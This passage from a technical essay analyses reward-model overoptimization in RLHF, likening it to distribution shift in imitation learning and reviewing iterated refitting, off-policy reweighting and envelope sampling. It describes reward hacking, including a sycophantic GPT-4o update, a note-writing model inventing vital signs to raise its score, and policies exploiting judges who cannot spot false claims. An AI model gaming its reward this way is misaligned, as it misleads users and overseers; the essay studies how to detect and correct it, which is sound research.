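A larger N makes both good answers and rare errors more likely to appear in the sample, so the first term falls and the second rises. In some problems, the loss provably grows as √N × ε. Even when the developer picks the best N for each problem, the loss can be on the order of ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the paper's pessimistic method. For ε = 0.001, those losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. In one of the paper's experiments, on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of the pessimistic method did not decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also derives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect score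 inevitably lowers true performance.

Averaging several reward models can weaken the effect. In the example with 100 answers, suppose the developer averages four models whose errors are independent. An unusual answer can beat the ordinary ones only if all four models overestimate it, which has a probability of 1 in 16. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten unusual answers falls from 99.9% to 48%. If all four models make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't help.

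The analogy holds for the worst-case bounds, which don't depend on the direction of the errors. The T²ε proof assumes the greatest possible loss at every step after the first mistake, and the bound for learned rewards allows every error to be an overestimate. But the direction does affect how often something close to the worst case happens. The handwriting program did much better than its bound because its wrong guesses usually did little damage. An optimizer is less likely to do that much better than its bound, because it favors the answers with the most damaging errors. In this respect, the planner that chose the ledge is a closer precedent than the cloned driver, because it also selected a plan that its model overrated.

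### Matching the data or beating it

Cloning succeeds when the learner does what the expert does. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy, good or bad, because regret only compares the learner with the expert. An ideal learner has the same distribution as its training data. This is why log loss can make cloning work, since a learner whose whole episodes look like the expert's faces little distribution shift.

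Developers usually fit reward models with log loss as well, and the result may predict people's choices between the reference policy's answers almost perfectly. But the aim is to give better answers than the reference policy, and that requires moving away from it. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the regret bound also shows how far. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward among the reference policy's answers to a prompt. Then

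gain in true reward ≤ √(C(π) − 1) × s

and, with γ as the root-mean-square centered error of the reward model,

average centered error ≤ √(C(π) − 1) × γ

The same factor therefore limits the gain and magnifies the error. If s = 0.2 and the developer wants a gain of 0.4, C must be at least 5, and the reward model's average error can then be up to 2γ. Keeping C at 1 would remove the risk but also rule out any gain. A useless reward model that gave every answer the same score would have γ = s, so a reward model's value depends on how far below s the developer can get γ.

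The targets become more alike if the developer aims only for policies that the data cover well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, for any comparison policy π*, their method with a suitable β has a regret of at most a constant times

√(C(π*) × log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The constant grows exponentially with the reward range. Competing with a policy that keeps only the best 1% of answers, for which C = 100, takes about 100 times as many comparisons as competing with the reference policy itself. This is a bit like imitating the best part of the data. The policy can improve on its average training example, but it has no guarantee against policies whose answers rarely appear in the data.

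The neural-network version of AggreVaTe sometimes beat its expert too, but it relied on information about costs that plain cloning doesn't use.

### What happens to the length of the task

A cloned policy's mistakes can compound over T steps, but a reward model usually scores a finished answer as a single action. Lambert and Calandra call this setup a *contextual bandit*, the standard name for a problem with one action and one reward per prompt.

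But answer length still matters through coverage, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If training doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens, the answer becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

Much smaller changes add up too. Suppose that at every position the reference policy chooses between two words with equal probability, and the trained policy chooses the first word 60% of the time. The mean squared ratio at one position is

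0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04

If the choices are independent, C is 1.04 to the power T, which is about 50 for 100 tokens and about 330 million for 500. The KL divergence grows only linearly, at 0.02 per token, so it is 2 and 10 at those lengths. The bound for learned rewards can therefore grow exponentially with length, whereas the bound for cloning grows only as T². The loss still can't exceed 1, so a long answer mainly makes the guarantee useless sooner.

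These figures may be far too pessimistic, because the effect of length depends on what the reward model gets wrong. Suppose its error depends only on whether an answer contains an apology. We can then sort the answers into two groups, those with apologies and those without. If training raises the share with apologies from 10% to 60%, the coverage coefficient for the two groups is 0.6²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9, or about 3.8, however long the answers are. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that some earlier guarantees use tighter measures of this kind, which reflect the structure of the policies or rewards.

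The difference also shrinks when a language model works as an agent. Its early commands determine what it reads later, just as a driver's steering determines what the driver sees. Lauffer and colleagues found that coding agents trained by behavioral cloning drifted further from the expert as a task went on. An agent trained on a learned reward could drift this way within each task, in addition to the shift that optimization causes over training.

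### Distribution shift or a faulty measure

The comparison so far assumes that overoptimization is a form of distribution shift, as Ackermann and colleagues argue. Lambert disagrees in his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, writing that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". He contrasts it with overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on held-out examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the reward model's scores rise on the validation set too, while users become less satisfied.

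If the policy scores well on new prompts, it has learned a way of getting high scores that carries over to those prompts. The reward model's scores for the policy's new answers may still be wrong, so the policy may generalize well even if the reward model doesn't.

It helps to distinguish three rewards for the same answer. Let r̂ be the learned reward, h the reward implied by the judges' choices if they saw the answer, and r the reward the developer really wants to maximize. Then

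r̂ − r = (r̂ − h) + (h − r)

The first bracket is the reward model's error in predicting how its judges will rate answers, and the second is the gap between those ratings and the goal. Optimization can enlarge both, because it can increase the share of answers that the reward model or the judges overrate. More labels from the same judges can reduce only the first. The analogy with imitation also covers only the first bracket, because regret in imitation is defined with the expert's action as correct, which leaves no second bracket.

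To separate the two explanations, a developer could ask the same kind of judges to compare the optimized policy's answers with the reference policy's. Suppose the reward model predicts that the judges will prefer the optimized policy's answers 70% of the time. If they prefer them only 45% of the time, and the reward model's predictions were accurate on the old answers, distribution shift is the better explanation. If they do prefer them 70% of the time, but the answers are less accurate or less useful by some independent standard, the judges' preferences are a faulty measure. Both problems could also occur together.

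Lambert's main example looks like a case of a faulty measure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The company withdrew it three days later. Its training had used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert reports that the offline benchmarks looked good and that people in A/B tests preferred the new model. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy. The people in the A/B tests saw the new model's own answers and still preferred them, so distribution shift in the reward model can't easily explain the whole failure. This assumes that their tastes were similar to those of the users whose ratings trained the reward model.

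The experiments with gold reward models show the opposite case. The gold model is both the judge and the goal, so h and r are the same by construction. When the gold score falls, the cause must be the learned model's failure to predict the gold model. These experiments prove that overoptimization can occur without faulty judges, but they can't measure how often faulty judges cause it in practice. Lambert uses the same experiments to illustrate overoptimization, which is consistent if the reward model itself counts as the faulty metric, but then the disagreement is partly about wording.

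He also describes an Anthropic test in which developers split the preference data in half and train a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimize a policy against one model and score it with both. A gap between the scores shows that the policy is exploiting errors particular to one model. But the test can't settle this dispute, because both models learned from the same kinds of answers and judges and may share errors.

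Ackermann and colleagues tested their explanation by correcting for the shift without collecting new labels. For each answer in an old comparison, they divided its probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference policy, then weighted the comparison by the product of the two ratios. They retrained the reward model on the weighted comparisons and continued training the policy. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary training produced summaries that the gold model rated above the dataset's summaries 62.9% of the time. The figure rose to 71.4% with one reweighted reward model and 73.6% with a second. ALICE uses much the same reweighting idea for imitation learning.

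This is weaker evidence for distribution shift than it first appears. The method also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each stage, which let the policy travel further. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the win rates were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| One reweighted reward model, KL reference moved | 68.6% |
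| Two reweighted reward models, KL reference moved | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the total gain came without any correction to the reward model. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, although no setting that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the full method. The correction was slight in the language experiments. Weights based on whole answers vary enormously, so they raised them to the power of 0.001. If the policy had doubled the probability of 20 tokens in each of the two answers being compared, the true weight would be about a trillion, but the flattened weight would be only 1.03. Their two-dimensional example is clearer because it used the full weights, and the policy came close to the best possible one after three rounds.

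Other researchers combine the two explanations. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model's errors as "decision-dependent", since optimization changes which answers the model scores. Huang, Zhan and colleagues point out that collecting new feedback during training reduces overoptimization, as we would expect if the old data covered too few answers. But if the same kind of judge both provides the new feedback and evaluates the result, the evaluation can't reveal a fault in the judge.

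## Whether DAgger's guarantee carries over to reward models

DAgger has an expert label the states that the learner reaches. The equivalent for a learned reward is to have people judge the trained policy's answers, then refit the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this practice as widespread in industry. DAgger's argument applies to it only partly, because the new labels fix the reward model's errors on answers it overrates but can miss good answers it underrates. The labels also help only if people judge the new answers correctly.

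Here π̂_i is the policy trained on the reward model r̂_i in round i, and π* is the policy with the highest true reward. True and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### The loop and its bound

In DAgger's form, the loop is:

1. Fit r̂_1 to comparisons between the reference policy's answers, and train π̂_1 on it.
2. In round i, draw new pairs of answers. In half of the pairs, one answer comes from π̂_i and the other from the reference policy. In the other half, both come from the reference policy.
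3. Ask people which answer in each pair is better.
4. Add these comparisons to those from all earlier rounds.
5. Fit r̂_{i+1} to all the comparisons, train π̂_{i+1} on it, and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation.

The even split follows Ross and Bagnell, who balanced exploration data against data from the current plan. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so it matters that the policy's answers are paired with the reference policy's. If people compared the policy's answers only with each other, their comparisons couldn't show that all of them were worse than the reference policy's.

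We can now follow DAgger's proof. Let a_i be the root-mean-square error of r̂_i on the difference in reward between the two answers in a mixed pair, and let b_i be the same error for pairs from the reference policy. If training finds a policy with at least as high a learned reward as π*, the regret is at most the overvaluation of π̂_i plus the undervaluation of π*. The mixed pairs contain π̂_i's own answers, so a_i limits the overvaluation directly. The undervaluation still needs a coverage coefficient:

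J(π*) − J(π̂_i) ≤ a_i + √C(π*) × b_i

The mean squared error over all of the round's pairs is (a_i² + b_i²)/2. Let ε_N be the lowest mean squared error that any single reward model in the class achieves on the pairs from all N rounds, and let γ_N be the average online regret. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because at least one policy does as well as the average, the best policy from the loop satisfies

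J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(2 × (1 + C(π*)) × (ε_N + γ_N))

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂, a dependence that DAgger also removes in imitation learning. It still depends on the coverage of π*, which has no counterpart in DAgger's theorem. With C(π*) = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.14.

People give choices rather than reward differences, so developers have to minimize log loss instead of squared error. If all differences lie between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most about 13 times the amount by which the model's log loss exceeds that of the true reward, so the argument still holds with a larger constant.

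### What the bound requires

The bound is useful only if one reward model can be accurate on every round's answers, including the odd ones that earlier policies found. Ackermann and colleagues assume that people's true reward is generally outside the class of models. In that case, ε_N can stay large no matter how many rounds the developer runs. High training error would reveal this problem in a dynamics model, but a reward model's log loss may also be high just because people disagree.

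The guarantee also requires low online regret. As with DAgger, the usual proof of low regret needs a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Even when the proof applies, reaching low regret can take many rounds. Suppose a reward model overrates ten unrelated answers by different amounts, and the policy always gives the one with the highest score. Each round exposes one mistake, so the developer needs ten sets of labels and ten training runs to find them all. The process is faster if the mistakes have a common cause, such as the reward model scoring apologies too highly, because correcting a few examples can then correct the rest.

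Finally, the labels have to be correct on the new answers. DAgger assumes this too, but the assumption is riskier for reward models because training rewards the policy for whatever the judges like.

### Overrated and underrated answers

In the earlier example, the reward model scores a bad answer 1 instead of 0 and correctly scores ordinary answers 0.5. The reference policy produces the bad answer one time in 1,000, but the policy trained with β = 0.05 produces it 96% of the time.

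Now people compare 100 of the trained policy's answers with answers from the reference policy. About 96 of these pairs contain the bad answer and an ordinary one. The reward model predicts that people will choose the bad answer in about 60 of them, but they choose it in about 36. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, so refitting lowers the bad answer's score. To get 96 such pairs from the reference policy alone, people would have to make about 48,000 comparisons.

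If both answers in each pair came from the trained policy, about 92 pairs in 100 would contain the bad answer twice. Only about eight would show that it was worse than an ordinary answer.

The opposite mistake gives a very different result. Suppose the rare answer is excellent, with a true reward of 1, but the reward model gives it 0. At β = 0.05, training makes this answer 22,000 times rarer, so the policy produces it about once in 22 million responses. People see only ordinary answers from this policy, and their choices match the reward model's predictions, so the policy's true reward stays at 0.5 when it could be 1.

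Only the reference policy's answers can reveal this mistake. With the even split, the excellent answer appears about 1.5 times per 1,000 comparisons on average, so seeing it 96 times takes about 64,000 comparisons. The overrated answer took 200 comparisons, counting both halves of the data. This difficulty appears in the bound as C(π*) = 1,000.

This problem doesn't arise in imitation learning with an expert, because the expert's label is the right action even if the learner has never tried it. A preference label only ranks the answers the judge is shown. Developers can recover some of the expert's advantage by adding expert-written answers to the comparisons. Suppose experts write half of the exploration answers and give the excellent answer half the time. The excellent answer then makes up about 25% of the exploration data, and C(π*) falls from 1,000 to about 4.

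A strong KL penalty also helps. With β = 1, training against the mistaken reward model lowers the excellent answer's probability only from 0.1% to 0.06%, so people will still see it occasionally. But the best policy under this penalty gives that answer only 0.16% of the time, so finding it gains little. In their work on imperfect reward models, Huang and colleagues proved a coverage guarantee that is also much tighter when the penalty is strong. With rewards between 0 and 1, each 0.01 that a policy falls short of the best one raises their upper bound on the coverage coefficient by about 0.09 at β = 1 and by about 5 × 10¹⁶ at β = 0.05.

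### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for chat assistants. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better one, so the labels were correct by construction.

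In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, if each round's training started again from the original policy. This was true even when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round. So the improvement came at least partly from labelling a later policy's answers, although the version with only the newest comparisons had four random seeds, while the others had eight.

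Pooling the comparisons from all rounds, as DAgger does, worked best. But by round four the pooled reward model had also been trained on four times as much data. A sample of 1,000 comparisons drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000, so the amount of data probably explains most of pooling's advantage.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also found that the distributions of learned and gold scores became more alike during training as the policy approached the answers the reward model had learned from, then moved apart as it went beyond them. Each reward model learns from the previous policy's answers, so the next policy can still produce new answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

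When each round started from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights improved the average result in each round, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A better reward model may not be enough to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a bad one.

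With 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from different rounds, or using the lowest of their scores, didn't match pooling the data. With 160 million, both methods came close to it by the fourth round. The experiment offers little evidence about underrated answers, because after the first round both answers in every new pair came from the latest trained policy.

### Reweighting the old labels

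Off-policy corrected reward modelling, by Ackermann and colleagues, reweights old comparisons toward the current policy's answers and needs no new labels. Their bound on the resulting error is proportional to the largest weight, and its sampling term falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, keeping that term the same size takes four times as many comparisons.

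In 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy, only about two would include the overrated answer. With exact weights at β = 0.05, those two would carry about 98% of the total weight, so the new reward model would depend almost entirely on two people's choices. Reweighting also nearly discards the comparisons that could show an underrated answer's value, because the current policy almost never gives that answer.

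The language experiments used nearly equal weights. The gold model preferred a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's summaries to the dataset's 80.5% of the time after ordinary training and 89.6% of the time after two corrections. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share rose from 47.3% to 75.4%. The gains on a chat task were smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5% for the Qwen model. These results come from single runs, and some of the gain may come from moving the KL penalty's reference point, as in the ablation described earlier.

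Their theory requires a new reward model after every policy update, but refitting more often made the results worse. They suspect that the reinforcement learning algorithm's own estimates of future reward, which they reset at each refit, hadn't had time to become accurate.

### Choosing which answers to label

Developers who can collect a few new labels can choose to label answers that neither policy gives often. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called *envelope sampling*. Its theory concerns the return after subtracting the KL penalty, so the ideal policy here is the one that maximizes this penalized return.

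Imagine changing the learned reward r̂ gradually into the true reward r. At each point, training would produce a slightly different policy, and together these policies form a path from the trained policy to the ideal one. The regret is a weighted sum, along this path, of the variance of the remaining error r − r̂ under each policy. If ρ is the distribution of the answers that people label, then

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × L × (variance of r − r̂ under ρ)

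where L is the largest probability ratio between any policy on the path and ρ. The formula uses variance because an equal error on every answer doesn't change the policy.

Nobody knows the path in advance, since it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the refitted one both lie within a certain distance of the current reward. They consider every policy that training on such a reward could produce, and choose answers to label with probability proportional to the highest probability any of these policies gives them. This distribution, called the envelope, minimizes the worst possible L. To sample from it, they draw answers from the policy trained on the current reward and keep the rarer ones more often. They acknowledge that developers typically can't check the assumption about distance.

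The envelope can reach underrated answers as well as overrated ones. In the example with the excellent answer, suppose the developer allows for errors as large as 1. If all the ordinary answers count as one answer, the excellent answer makes up 49% of the envelope. If there are 999 equally likely ordinary answers, its share falls to 0.1%, because the reward model might have misjudged any of them. This is still far better than one in 22 million, but no better than sampling from the reference policy.

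Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring model rewarded recorded vital signs, so training encouraged the first model to invent them. A stronger model, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model used these labels to rewrite the scoring instructions.

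The second task used 58 trivia questions for which the user suggested a wrong answer. The judge was a language model instructed to reward agreement with the user. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true reward. The policy originally chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and training on the uncorrected judge with β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%.

| Source of the labelled answers | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Wrong trivia answers after 256 labels |
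|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 29 of 192 | 0.589 | 33.5% |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 1 of 192 | 0.680 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 4 of 192 | 0.666 | 2.1% |

The middle row shows one round of the DAgger-style loop, which captured nearly all of the improvement in both tasks. It did slightly better than the envelope on the clinical notes, though the difference in quality was within the margin of error. The two methods also chose 17 of the same 24 notes across three runs.

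The difference was clearer in a simulation. The judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts, and the trained policy concentrated on the one with the highest score. Labels on the policy's own outputs corrected only that mistake, and regret stayed above 3.4 however many labels the researchers used. Regret fell below 0.2 with 64 labels from the envelope. Further rounds of the loop might have found the other three mistakes, but each would have needed another training run.

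The aim changes again if the reward model is pessimistic, meaning that it gives low scores wherever it is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) study policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings, only a few of which have reward labels. They prove that the part of the regret bound that labels can reduce depends on the uncertainty in states the best policy visits. Their method refits the reward model after each label, then picks an uncertain state that seems to lead to high rewards. It needs few labels in their experiments, but it predicts where rewards are high using the current reward model, which may have underrated the best states.

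### Judges that the policy can mislead

If judges make the same mistakes about the new answers as the reward model does, the loop won't correct those mistakes. Its bound applies to regret measured by h, the reward implied by the judges' choices. The true regret can exceed this regret by the amount h overrates the trained policy plus the amount it underrates the best one.

Suppose the bad answer contains a false claim that judges can't check, and so they judge it as if its reward were 1. Even if the first reward model correctly gives it 0, enough comparisons from the reference policy will train a later one to give it 1. With β = 0.05, the next policy then gives this answer 96% of the time, as before. The judges go on choosing the bad answer as often as the reward model predicts, so the loop's own data don't reveal the error that the loop introduced.

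In the trivia task, the result depended on who supplied the labels. The corrections worked because they contained the true reward. If the developers had asked the judge that favored agreement to relabel the answers, it would have given the same scores, and the error would have stayed at 37.7%. With β = 0.125, the same judge raised the error to about 90%.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a method that labels the policy's new answers automatically, without using the gold model again. Its win rate on summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. But results varied widely between runs, and the method did slightly better than ordinary training on the chat task with a model of the same size. This is therefore only weak evidence that new answers are of little use without reliable new labels.

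### Refitting against demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations, so nobody has to judge the learner's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes how the algorithm repeats two steps. It picks a reward function that scores the expert well above the learner's policies, then trains a new policy on that reward. If the learner finds behavior that the current reward overrates, the next reward function can score that behavior lower, while the demonstrations still show what good behavior looks like. If the class of reward functions contains the true reward, and no function in the class scores the expert more than a small amount above the learner, then the learner's true return is at most that amount below the expert's.

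The guarantee compares the learner only with the expert, so the learner may do no better than the demonstrations. The learner also has to practice in the environment, which protects it from compounding error but can be very slow. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of interactions grows exponentially with the length of the task. With two actions and 20 steps, that is on the order of a million interactions. They reduce this to a polynomial number by starting the learner's practice from states in the demonstrations, but the regret can then grow with the square of the task's length, as it does for cloning. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes these starts with ordinary ones.
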